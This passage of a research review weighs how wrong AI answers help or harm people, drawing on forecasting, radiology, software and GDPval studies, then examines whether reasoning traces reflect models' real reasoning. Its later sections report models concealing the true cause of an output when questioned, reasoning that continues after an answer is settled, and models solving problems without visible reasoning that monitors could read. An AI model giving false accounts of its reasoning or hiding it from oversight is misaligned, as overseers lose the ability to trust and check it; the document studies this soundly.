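The best evidence for useful wrong answers comes from forecasting. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to predict six quantities about five weeks ahead (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model instructed to follow the practices of the best human forecasters. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things had happened before). A control group had an older, weaker chatbot instructed not to make forecasts.

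The biased assistant's forecasts were poor. The table compares its forecasts with the errors of the people who used it. People's errors are given in standard deviations of the control group's errors, and lower is better.

| Quantity | Biased assistant's own forecast | Error with biased assistant | Error in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 13% too high | 0.41 | 0.89 |
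| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 471% too high | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Computing rate of the Bitcoin network | 57% too high | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| Commercial flights in operation | 46% too high | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| AI papers published in a month | 322% too high | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Roubles per US dollar | 70% too high | 0.78 | 0.67 |

People with the biased assistant had smaller errors than the control group on five of the six questions, and their average error was 28% lower. For people with the good assistant, it was 24% lower. This odd ranking depends on the Bitcoin question, which many people seem to have thought was about the price of a bitcoin. Without that question, the reductions are 29% for the biased assistant and 41% for the good one.

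A number that is 46% too high can help someone who would otherwise be wrong by a factor of ten. On the flights question, errors varied only a tenth as much with the biased assistant as in the control group, so the assistant seems to have kept people from making wild guesses. Similarly, 533 is a poor answer to the counting problem but would improve on a guess of 50.

Whether the biased assistant improved the combined forecasts depends on the Bitcoin question. Over all six questions, the error of each group's median forecast averaged 0.41 with the biased assistant and 0.55 in the control group. Without the Bitcoin question, the group with the biased assistant did worse, averaging 0.28 against the control group's 0.15. Wild guesses have little effect on a median, so the remaining error on those five questions probably came from the assistant's bias, which many people now shared. A wrong answer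 may therefore improve people's individual answers but make their combined answer worse.

This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of wrong answers, since the assistant was biased on every question. But the control group also had a chatbot, so the results don't show whether people did better than they would have without AI. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that the assistants could in principle have made people's forecasts worse than they would have been alone, though they think this is unlikely. Scoring answers only as right or wrong also misses this kind of help, because a forecast can get closer to the truth and still be wrong.

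In a smaller experiment from May 2026, people predicted hourly bicycle rentals more accurately than a deliberately weakened model. For *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained the model on too little data, so that it learned odd patterns such as higher demand in strong winds. The 42 participants saw the model's predictions and charts of how each factor affected those predictions. They practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true figure after each one. On new cases, their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model.

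People had evidently corrected some of the model's errors, but nobody worked without the model, so they might have done just as well using only their common sense about wind and bicycles. When asked where the model went wrong, they chose the right range of values 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Access to a chatbot that could explain the model made no difference. The results are preliminary, and the charts are a very different kind of explanation from a written trace.

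### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical experiments more often measure the effect of wrong answers separately, because researchers can plant errors in the advice. They mostly find that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without it.

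Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
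|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops are larger than the harm done by wrong advice, because part of each is the loss of good advice. If very experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly unaided, for example, wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points, not 37. The suggestions also came without reasoning, so the radiologists had no argument that might have revealed the error.

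NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, were given six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The training evidently did not fully protect them. But the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the aim as comparing wrong advice with error-free advice, so the difference in scores again includes the benefit of good advice as well as any harm from wrong advice.

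*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with nearly the design needed to measure what reasoning adds to a wrong answer. The researchers had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, and left GPT-4's mistakes in.

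| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy from no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% (first choice) | +2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

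Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. The last column doesn't support that very well, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Part of the gain probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, though this restriction also removed many of the cases where help could have mattered.

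Each of the two single-diagnosis conditions had only four or five wrong diagnoses, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The share of wrong diagnoses that doctors followed also doesn't measure how much harm they did, because some of those doctors would have got the case wrong anyway. Even so, the experiment gives no sign that reasoning made wrong diagnoses safer or more dangerous.

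Radiologists did worst with the list of five possibilities, which is surprising because it showed them that other diagnoses were plausible. Recchia and colleagues had found that arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong. Perhaps ranking the diagnoses made the first one seem more authoritative, whereas opposing arguments didn't favor either answer. This is only a guess, because the tasks were so different.

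Trials that average results across right and wrong advice often find small benefits. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial from 2024, 50 physicians did not diagnose significantly better with a language model than with their usual resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that the model did well on its own. Such an average could result from doctors ignoring good advice, following bad advice, or both.

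### Which experiments isolate wrong answers

| Experiment | What people saw | Are wrong AI answers separated? | Comparison with no AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Free conversation | Partly, by how the AI does alone | Yes |
| Bowman and colleagues | Free conversation | No | Yes |
| Recchia and colleagues, first | Free conversation | Yes, by the AI's earlier answer | People's own first guesses |
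| Recchia and colleagues, second | Answer with reasoning | Yes | Ten people, not randomised |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | Free conversation | Biased on every question | No, a weaker chatbot |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Predictions and charts | No, in the accuracy results | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Answer only | Yes | No |
| Trial of 44 physicians | ChatGPT's suggestions | Yes, one group got planted errors | No |
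| Spitzer and colleagues | Answer, list or reasoning | Yes, for how often doctors followed them | Yes |

In the study by Si and colleagues, wrong explanations lowered accuracy by 14 points. That study also analyzed wrong answers separately and included an unaided group, but it had no group that saw only the verdict. None of these studies used mathematical proofs, where an error can leave most of the argument intact.

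*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), covers many more studies, 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, but addresses a different question. By Recchia and colleagues' account, people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The 2022 and 2023 studies alone showed no clear difference. Teams tended to do worse than the better of the two on decisions, but better when creating content. They usually beat both the person and the AI when the person was better than the AI, and did worse than the AI when the AI was better.

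That last pattern fits the idea that people need some knowledge of their own to recognise a wrong answer. But a person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than they would have done without it, as people using GPT-4o for mathematics did in ChatBench. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show that AI harms its users, and it doesn't separate out the cases where the AI was wrong. Kruschel and colleagues, citing a 2026 meta-analysis by Haag and other work, say that few studies have tested whether explanations help people identify a model's errors.

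### What separates help from harm

Expertise is the best documented protection against wrong AI output. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many images correctly as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. The review that cites the study of 223 professionals also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. Researchers can't assign experience at random, so even in an experiment, other differences between the groups may explain these results.

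In the forecasting study, however, Schoenegger and colleagues sorted people by a short test of forecasting skill and found that the biased assistant helped the better and worse halves about equally. The test was crude, and the people in the top half were not experts. But a wrong answer can also be more useful to people who know less, because someone with no idea how many flights there are in a day gains from any reasonable figure. Expertise seems to matter most when the AI's answer is worse than what the reader would have produced alone.

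How easily people can check an answer probably matters too, though the evidence comes mainly from comparing studies. Bowman and colleagues' participants could search a story for the model's quotations, and they did better than would be expected if they had simply copied the model. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers could search the whole web but had no expertise in surgery or Lojban, and searching made them more confident in wrong answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a correlation between how hard AI output is to verify and how much people defer to it. To test the effect directly, an experimenter could give two groups the same wrong trace and give only one group an easy way to check the step that fails.

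The evidence on time pressure is weaker still, because none of these experiments varied only the time allowed. Recchia and colleagues cite a review which found that a heavy mental workload makes people more likely to accept automated advice. Yet Bowman and colleagues saw a larger gain on the task with a five-minute limit (28 points) than on the other task (18 points). The limit made help valuable, because people who have time to read the stories answer about 94% of the questions correctly without any AI. A deadline may therefore increase both the benefit of a right answer and the harm of a wrong one. Extra time does not guarantee that people avoid that harm, as the freelancers' 20 minutes of research showed.

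ChatBench randomly assigned people either to answer questions before consulting the AI or to go straight to it. With GPT-4o, both groups did equally well, averaging 75% across the five subjects. With Llama, which made many more mistakes, those who answered first averaged about 70% and the others 67%. Those who answered first did better in all five subjects, by 2 to 6 points. This is consistent with a first answer protecting people from wrong advice, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

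Bowman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), in which teams did worse when the AI gave its answer and rationale before the person had tried the problem. Some of Bowman and colleagues' own participants put off asking for the model's answer for that reason. But participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiments still moved towards wrong answers, even though all of them gave a first probability. Many had started near 50%, so they had little initial opinion to defend. Writing down a first answer probably helps most when the person has reasons for it, such as having noticed that 15 is in both lists before reading Trace B.

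## How much time a wrong answer saves or costs

Most of the experiments above measured how often people were right, not how long they took. To value a wrong answer in minutes, let T be the time a person needs to do a task alone, r the time to review the AI's attempt, p the chance that the attempt is right, and s the time to finish the task after a wrong attempt. The expected time with the AI is

r + (1 − p)s,

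and the AI is worth using if this is less than T. Suppose that T is 60 minutes, r is 15 minutes and p is 0.4.

| What happens after a wrong attempt | s | Expected time with the AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person repairs it | 40 | 15 + 0.6 × 40 = 39 | 21 |
| The person discards it and starts again | 60 | 15 + 0.6 × 60 = 51 | 9 |
| It misleads the person, who loses time | 90 | 15 + 0.6 × 90 = 69 | −9 |

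The difference T − s is a kind of partial credit in minutes. It is 20 for the wrong attempt that the person can repair, 0 for the discarded one and −30 for the misleading one. In this example, the AI saves time on average as long as s is below 75 minutes. Repairable mistakes help a lot here. If the person discarded every wrong attempt, the AI would have to be right 60% of the time instead of 40% to bring the expected time down to 39 minutes.

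### Redoing failed work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar formula to 220 tasks from OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, covering 44 occupations, including accounting, nursing and film editing. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. In the paper's calculation, the expert tries the model once and redoes the whole task unless the model's work is better than a human expert's. This sets s equal to T, which means a failed draft saves no time when the expert redoes the task.

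GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and beat the human expert 39% of the time. The expected time is therefore

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as working alone.

| Model | Beats the human expert | Speed with one try | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
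| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

A model has to win about 28% of the time to make up for the time experts spend reviewing its answers. GPT-4o won less often than that, so it made experts slower. All four models are well behind today's best.

Assuming that the expert redoes every failed draft is probably too pessimistic. When other experts rated the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human's work, they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic and 23% better than the human's work. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, the expected time would fall to about 185 minutes, and the expert would be 2.2 times as fast. Changing which drafts are redone affects the expected time far more than choosing between GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

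*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates that experts using GPT-5 would work at 1.12× their unaided speed if every failed draft needed a full redo, and at 3.56× if repairs took no time. But a misleading draft can take longer than a full redo, so the true figure could be below 1.12×. GPT-5 would slow experts down if finishing from a failed draft took more than 476 minutes on average, which is only 18% longer than starting afresh.

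The 109 minutes are also an imperfect measure of r because they come from graders comparing deliverables. Someone checking a draft for their own use might take more or less time.

### Repairing code

METR's *Research Update* (2025) estimates s directly for software. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve them. METR then reviewed 15 of the model's solutions by hand. None was ready to merge, and all had at least three kinds of problem, such as missing tests or poor documentation.

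The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix each solution. The average was 26 minutes for the four that passed the maintainers' tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed. Outcome scoring would give each of those 11 a zero, although repairing one would take about 30 minutes less than resolving a typical issue from scratch. Time spent reviewing the solution would reduce that saving, and a review longer than 30 minutes would eliminate it.

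These figures are weak evidence because nobody timed an actual repair. METR calls them very rough, and the people who made them had the maintainers' finished code to compare with. A programmer without that code might take much longer to find what was wrong.

In a larger study, METR (2026) had four maintainers review 296 AI solutions to issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. They also recorded how long each review took and how long they would need to write the solution themselves, but METR's published results don't include these times. METR suggests studying the time needed to reach a finished solution, which would measure the whole formula at once.

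### Timing people who use AI

Some studies have timed people from start to finish, which measures r and s together. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used recorded times for experts doing the 220 GDPval tasks alone and with AI. The times with AI include writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. When the tasks were weighted by their importance to the US economy, experts with AI took about 23% less time. The work experts did with AI also seems to have been better, since an AI working alone matched it only about half as often as it matched the work of unaided experts.

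The time saving is uncertain. The paper gives a 95% interval from −5% to 46%, apparently only for tasks on which the AI alone matched the assisted expert. Each task has just one recorded time with AI and one without. As with accuracy, the average may hide the effect of bad AI output.

Whether AI saves time also depends on how people use it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that workers who used AI to help with parts of a task were 24.3% faster, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower and spent more of their time reviewing and debugging.

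A METR trial from early 2025 found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on issues where they could use AI. Lijo reanalysed its 246 issues and found that AI could have helped on between 3% and 82% of them. The range is so wide because each issue was done only once, with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. For the same reason, a trial like this can estimate the average value of wrong attempts but not the value of a particular one.

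In METR's follow-up with late-2025 tools, returning developers took 18% less time with AI. But METR (2026) considers these results a poor guide to the real effect. Some developers avoided submitting tasks they would hate to do without AI, and some worked on other things while an agent ran, which made their time hard to record.

### When attempts are plentiful

If the AI can easily produce another attempt, the person can discard a wrong one and try again. When each attempt takes r minutes to review and is right with probability p, finding a right one takes r/p minutes on average. In the example with r = 15 and p = 0.4, that is 37.5 minutes, which is less than the 40 minutes it takes to repair a wrong attempt, so the person should ask for a new one. If p were 0.1, finding a right attempt would take 150 minutes on average, and repair would be much faster. Wrong attempts are therefore most useful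 on hard tasks, where right ones are rare.

This calculation assumes that a model that has just failed is as likely to succeed next time as it was before. GDPval's figures for repeated tries rest on the same assumption, which is optimistic if a model keeps failing on the same tasks. When Zeinali and colleagues gave the model GLM 5.2 four attempts at each task instead of one, the estimated value of its successful work rose by only 26%.

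Research mathematics is the extreme case, since a model can write hundreds of proofs while few people can check even one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* studies how an AI filter can reduce the number of wrong proofs that reach those people without losing many right ones. If the filter removes a share g of the wrong attempts and a share f of the right ones, the number of expert reviews for each right solution found is

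1 + (1 − p)(1 − g) / (p(1 − f)).

Suppose one attempt in 20 is right, so p = 0.05. With no filter, experts review 20 attempts for each right one. The table shows how this number falls with three filters that each lose at most 5% of the right solutions. The shares removed come from tests on First Proof problems with the model gpt-oss-120b.

| Filter | Wrong attempts removed | Reviews per right solution |
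|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| Separate search for errors | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| The same, with a trained checker | 62.3% | 8.5 |

In the separate search, the model first splits the solution into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each. It then checks every suspected error 16 times, and the filter rejects the solution if enough of those checks find that one error is real and serious. Across three benchmarks, this reduced the number of wrong attempts needing review by 46% on average compared with voting, and by 57% with the trained checker. The cut-off was set using the same solutions it was tested on, so a filter might reject more right solutions on new problems.

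The filter keeps solutions with only minor errors, which are usually quick to repair. It discards those with serious errors, however useful the rest may be. This makes sense if at least one solution is correct. If none is, experts get nothing from the search and might do better to read the most promising wrong attempt.

### When the reviewer misses the error

The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises a wrong attempt, but earlier experiments found that readers miss many flaws. Let d be the chance that the reviewer notices that an attempt is wrong, and c the time that somebody eventually loses to an error the reviewer missed. The expected time becomes

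r + (1 − p)[ds + (1 − d)c].

Suppose the person notices 70% of wrong attempts and discards those. The measured time, which covers only the review and the redone work, is 15 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 60 ≈ 40 minutes. This looks better than the 51 minutes of a reviewer who catches everything, but only because the person spends no time fixing the errors they miss. If each missed error is counted as c minutes, the AI is worth using only if c is below 110. First Proof's negative scores serve a similar purpose to c.

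Missed errors have made people look faster. Lijo applies this reasoning to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but made 24.5 more errors per 100 people, so the saving disappears if an error takes more than about 47 minutes to fix.

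Reviewers can also reject good work. In METR's 2026 study, the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. If the person in the example wrongly rejected 32% of correct attempts and redid them, the expected time would rise from 51 to 59 minutes, leaving almost no saving. This estimate is pessimistic because the maintainers judged the human solutions to be about 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so most of the rejected ones probably needed little work.

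Nor is r fixed, because reviewers decide how carefully to check. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. If q is the chance that a draft is wrong and R is the time to repair it, the best checking time is

V = κ ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = κ/(c − R).

Checking isn't worth the time when the error rate is below q₀, which is 0.85% with κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600 minutes. A reviewer who knows that 30% of drafts are wrong should check each one for about 18 minutes. A reviewer who mistakenly believes the figure is 3% will check for about 6 minutes and miss ten times as many errors. The second reviewer spends about 12 fewer minutes checking each draft, but the missed errors lead to a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

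Lijo tested how such misplaced trust affected an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs containing nine figures each. In the main comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was given this rate, it caught every error. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. It corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the misses came from checking too little. People might behave differently, and a wrong figure in a table is easier to recognise than a missing step in a proof.

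## Whether the written reasoning must be the model's real reasoning

The time formulas above treat the AI's output as something to check and repair, and the repair takes the same time however the model produced that output. Someone who wants to know what the model can do also needs the trace to be faithful, meaning that it accurately records how the model reached its answer.

### Two ways to get 466

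Trace A ends with 333 + 200 − 67 = 466, and two very different models could have written it. Suppose the first actually works through the steps, divides 1000 by 15 and rounds 66.67 to the nearest whole number. The second was trained on a similar question about the integers below 1000. The answer to that question is 466 because it excludes 1000, which is a multiple of 5. The second model recalls 466, then writes a derivation and uses 67 to make the total 466.

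A reader solving the counting problem can ignore this difference, because the same correction works in both cases. The steps need to be valid and relevant, wherever they came from.

An evaluator who wants to predict the model's next answer does need to know whether the written reasoning is the model's real reasoning. If the next question is about the integers from 1 to 400, the first model will round 26.67 up to 27 and answer 186, which is again one too few. The second may well answer 187, which is right. The seven-mark rubric gives both models 5 marks, which is fair to the first, because it knows the method and rounds badly, but credits the second with a method it didn't use. Being able to write out the method is also an ability, but it doesn't show that the model would use the method on a question whose answer it can't recall. Checking the steps, as Nwadike and colleagues recommend, wouldn't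 distinguish the two models, because their text is identical.

### Changing the reasoning to see what happens

One way to test whether written reasoning affects a model's output is to alter the reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models normally included more than 99% of the time, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers edited the model's reasoning to include a reason for leaving that item out, as if the model had written it. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had exploited Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing.

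| Model | Lists that kept the item, extreme reason | Lists that kept the item, plausible reason | Admitted the influence, extreme reason | Admitted the influence, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The written reasoning clearly affected the answers across 45,000 lists, a third of which had nothing inserted. But the models usually explained the omission another way, for example by claiming they had wanted a range of scientific fields.

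The admission rates are probably somewhat too low. The researchers counted an admission only if the model both restated the inserted reason and accepted it as its own. The 30,000 follow-up answers also seem to include lists that still contained the item, which would affect DeepSeek-R1 most. Neither point can explain the results for Qwen3-8B, which nearly always dropped the item and hardly ever admitted why.

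These lists have no right answers, so the experiment isn't direct evidence about wrong ones. It also tested what models wrote when questioned afterwards, but the original trace contained the real cause. An evaluator deciding what credit to give Trace A should therefore work from the trace and put little weight on the model's later account of its mistake.

Researchers could test Trace A the same way, by changing 67 to 66 in the text and letting the model continue. If it still answers 466, the written subtraction probably didn't produce the answer. If it answers 467, the written subtraction influences the answer, which is some support for giving the model credit for the method.

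### Whether the text reveals which steps mattered

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a version of the step-value formula to measure the influence of each step in small Qwen models' solutions to 180 mathematics problems. After each step, they counted how many of 50 continuations reached the trace's own final answer, whether or not that answer was right. They called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching that answer by more than 10 percentage points.

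In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The two steps look equally important, but the first had no effect. The second uncovered a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Language models served as judges in a test of whether consequential steps can be found from a solution's text, so people might do better or worse. Only about 2% of the steps in the test solutions were consequential. Without special training, the best judge scored about a ninth of the maximum that the noise in the measurements would allow. Training helped much more on solutions with wrong answers than on those with right answers. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in solutions with right answers.

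This is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to find where a wrong solution went wrong, but it may only reflect how easy some of the steps were to spot. In wrong solutions, the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer. Du and colleagues suggest that models without extended reasoning often make up a wrong answer at the end instead of building towards it. The sound steps before such an ending would then show little about how the model got there. The judges did even worse at finding the steps that changed the chance of a *correct* answer, which are the steps that partial credit is meant to reward.

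An argument can need a step that had no measured influence on the model's answer, such as the subtraction when the model would reach 467 without writing it. A rubric for assessing the argument should give marks for that step, but those marks shouldn't be used to measure how the step affected the model.

### Steps written after the answer is settled

A model may also settle on an answer and keep writing as if it were still deciding. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this in nine open-weight models on seven reasoning benchmarks. After each step, they used the model's internal state to estimate the probability it gave to the correct answer, and counted anything above 30% as a commitment. They also checked whether the text had already stated that answer. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. They labeled the mismatches with overlapping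 types, and 58.0% of the labels marked steps where the internal estimate had stopped changing but the reasoning continued.

Many of these steps seem to have been unnecessary to the model. Replacing their text barely changed accuracy, while replacing other steps reduced it more. Three language models that read only the text misclassified most of the steps.

The 61.9% is less alarming than it looks, though. A clear derivation states its answer last, so a model that foresees 467 while writing out a correct subtraction counts as a mismatch. This doesn't make the derivation less useful to readers, since textbook authors also know the answer before they write the solution, but it does mean an evaluator can't tell from the steps how the model found the answer.

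The study provides little evidence about wrong answers because its measure tracks only the correct one. Suppose the correct answer is 467, but a model works toward 466 from the start and never considers 467. Its internal estimate for 467 stays low and its text never states 467, so the measure counts every step as agreement between the two, even if the model chose 466 before it began writing.

Du and colleagues' continuations partly fill this gap because they follow whatever answer the model gave. In models without extended reasoning, only 1% to 3% of wrong solutions were more likely than not to reach their wrong answer at every point from the first step. Du and colleagues tested extended reasoning only on the smallest model, where the figure was 12%. With extended reasoning, that model approached its wrong answer gradually in 59% of cases and in one sudden jump in 24%.

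Right answers were often settled much earlier. With extended reasoning, 61% of all the smallest model's solutions were likely, at every point, to end in a correct answer, compared with 24% without it. In these small models, at least, wrong answers mostly developed as the model wrote. A wrong trace may therefore be better evidence of how a model got its answer than a right one, though nobody has shown this for the best current systems.

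### Correct answers with invalid traces

Validity is easier to check than faithfulness, but checking it usually requires a judge who can make mistakes. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on such a judge by using artificial school mathematics problems. Because a program generates each problem, the quantities that each step should use are known, and the program can check a trace line by line. They trained a small model only on valid solutions to problems with up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer problems too.

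| Operations needed | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Of those traces, share with no error in form or arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51% |

The last column covers traces whose faults show up only when they are compared with the problem. Nearly all of them had a step that used the wrong quantity. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands, so a solution could use the number of manatees where it needs the number of glands and still get the right answer.

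Lucky answers are unusually common in this setting. The arithmetic wraps around at 23, so every answer is between 0 and 22, and always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. The 31.6% therefore doesn't show how often larger models solve ordinary problems correctly with invalid reasoning. The increase with difficulty is more worrying, because people most want to rely on traces for hard problems, where they can't easily check the answer.

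The figures cover only correct answers, so they don't show how often wrong answers contain valid steps. Like Trace C, they weaken the assumption that a right answer shows sound reasoning. A grader who checks the arithmetic in a wrong answer without going back to the question would miss the same faults. But the figures don't measure faithfulness, because the model may really have made the mistake in its trace.

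Another experiment in the study suggests that a trace can help a model even when a person cannot follow part of it. Puduppully and colleagues jumbled the opening of every training trace, about a fifth of its text, and trained a new model on the result. The new model also wrote jumbled openings, and none of its traces passed the check. It still got 60% of the longest problems right, compared with 58% for the original model and 18% for a model trained to answer without a trace. The result is another reason to be cautious about using a model in place of a human reader, as TraceLift does.

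### Summaries in place of traces

All these studies used models whose reasoning the researchers could read. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because their developers don't publish the reasoning. Outsiders who use many of the strongest systems get only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning.

OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026, for example, contained 722 papers in 372 groups of results, and OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists "10 summaries of the model's reasoning" among the details the company published. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that only those ten results come with the prompts, and object to the summaries being labelled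 "reasoning traces". Willison (2026) notes that an earlier OpenAI release of ten proofs came with a model's reconstruction of how it had found them, based on traces that the company kept private.

Mathematicians can use a proof without the trace. By Leech and colleagues' count, 42% of the October results come with a complete proof that a computer can check. The release also includes unfinished work, since OpenAI claims only special cases for about 100 of the 372 problems (27%).

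Evaluators interested in failed reasoning get much less. About 3,600 problems led to no published result, and none of the ten summaries covers any of them. Some of the attempts at those problems may contain a good method with one gap, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

Even a summary of a failed attempt would be a poor substitute for the trace. An evaluator can't restart the model from the middle of a summary to measure a step's value, or use the summary to count the approaches the model abandoned. A summary of Trace A might include the miscounted overlap, or it might show only that the model used inclusion–exclusion, which would earn the marks for method and hide the error. OpenAI could score the full traces itself, but others would have to trust its scores.

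*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Publishing every trace would therefore help less than it once would have, which strengthens the case for the longer tests that supporters of outcome scoring favour.
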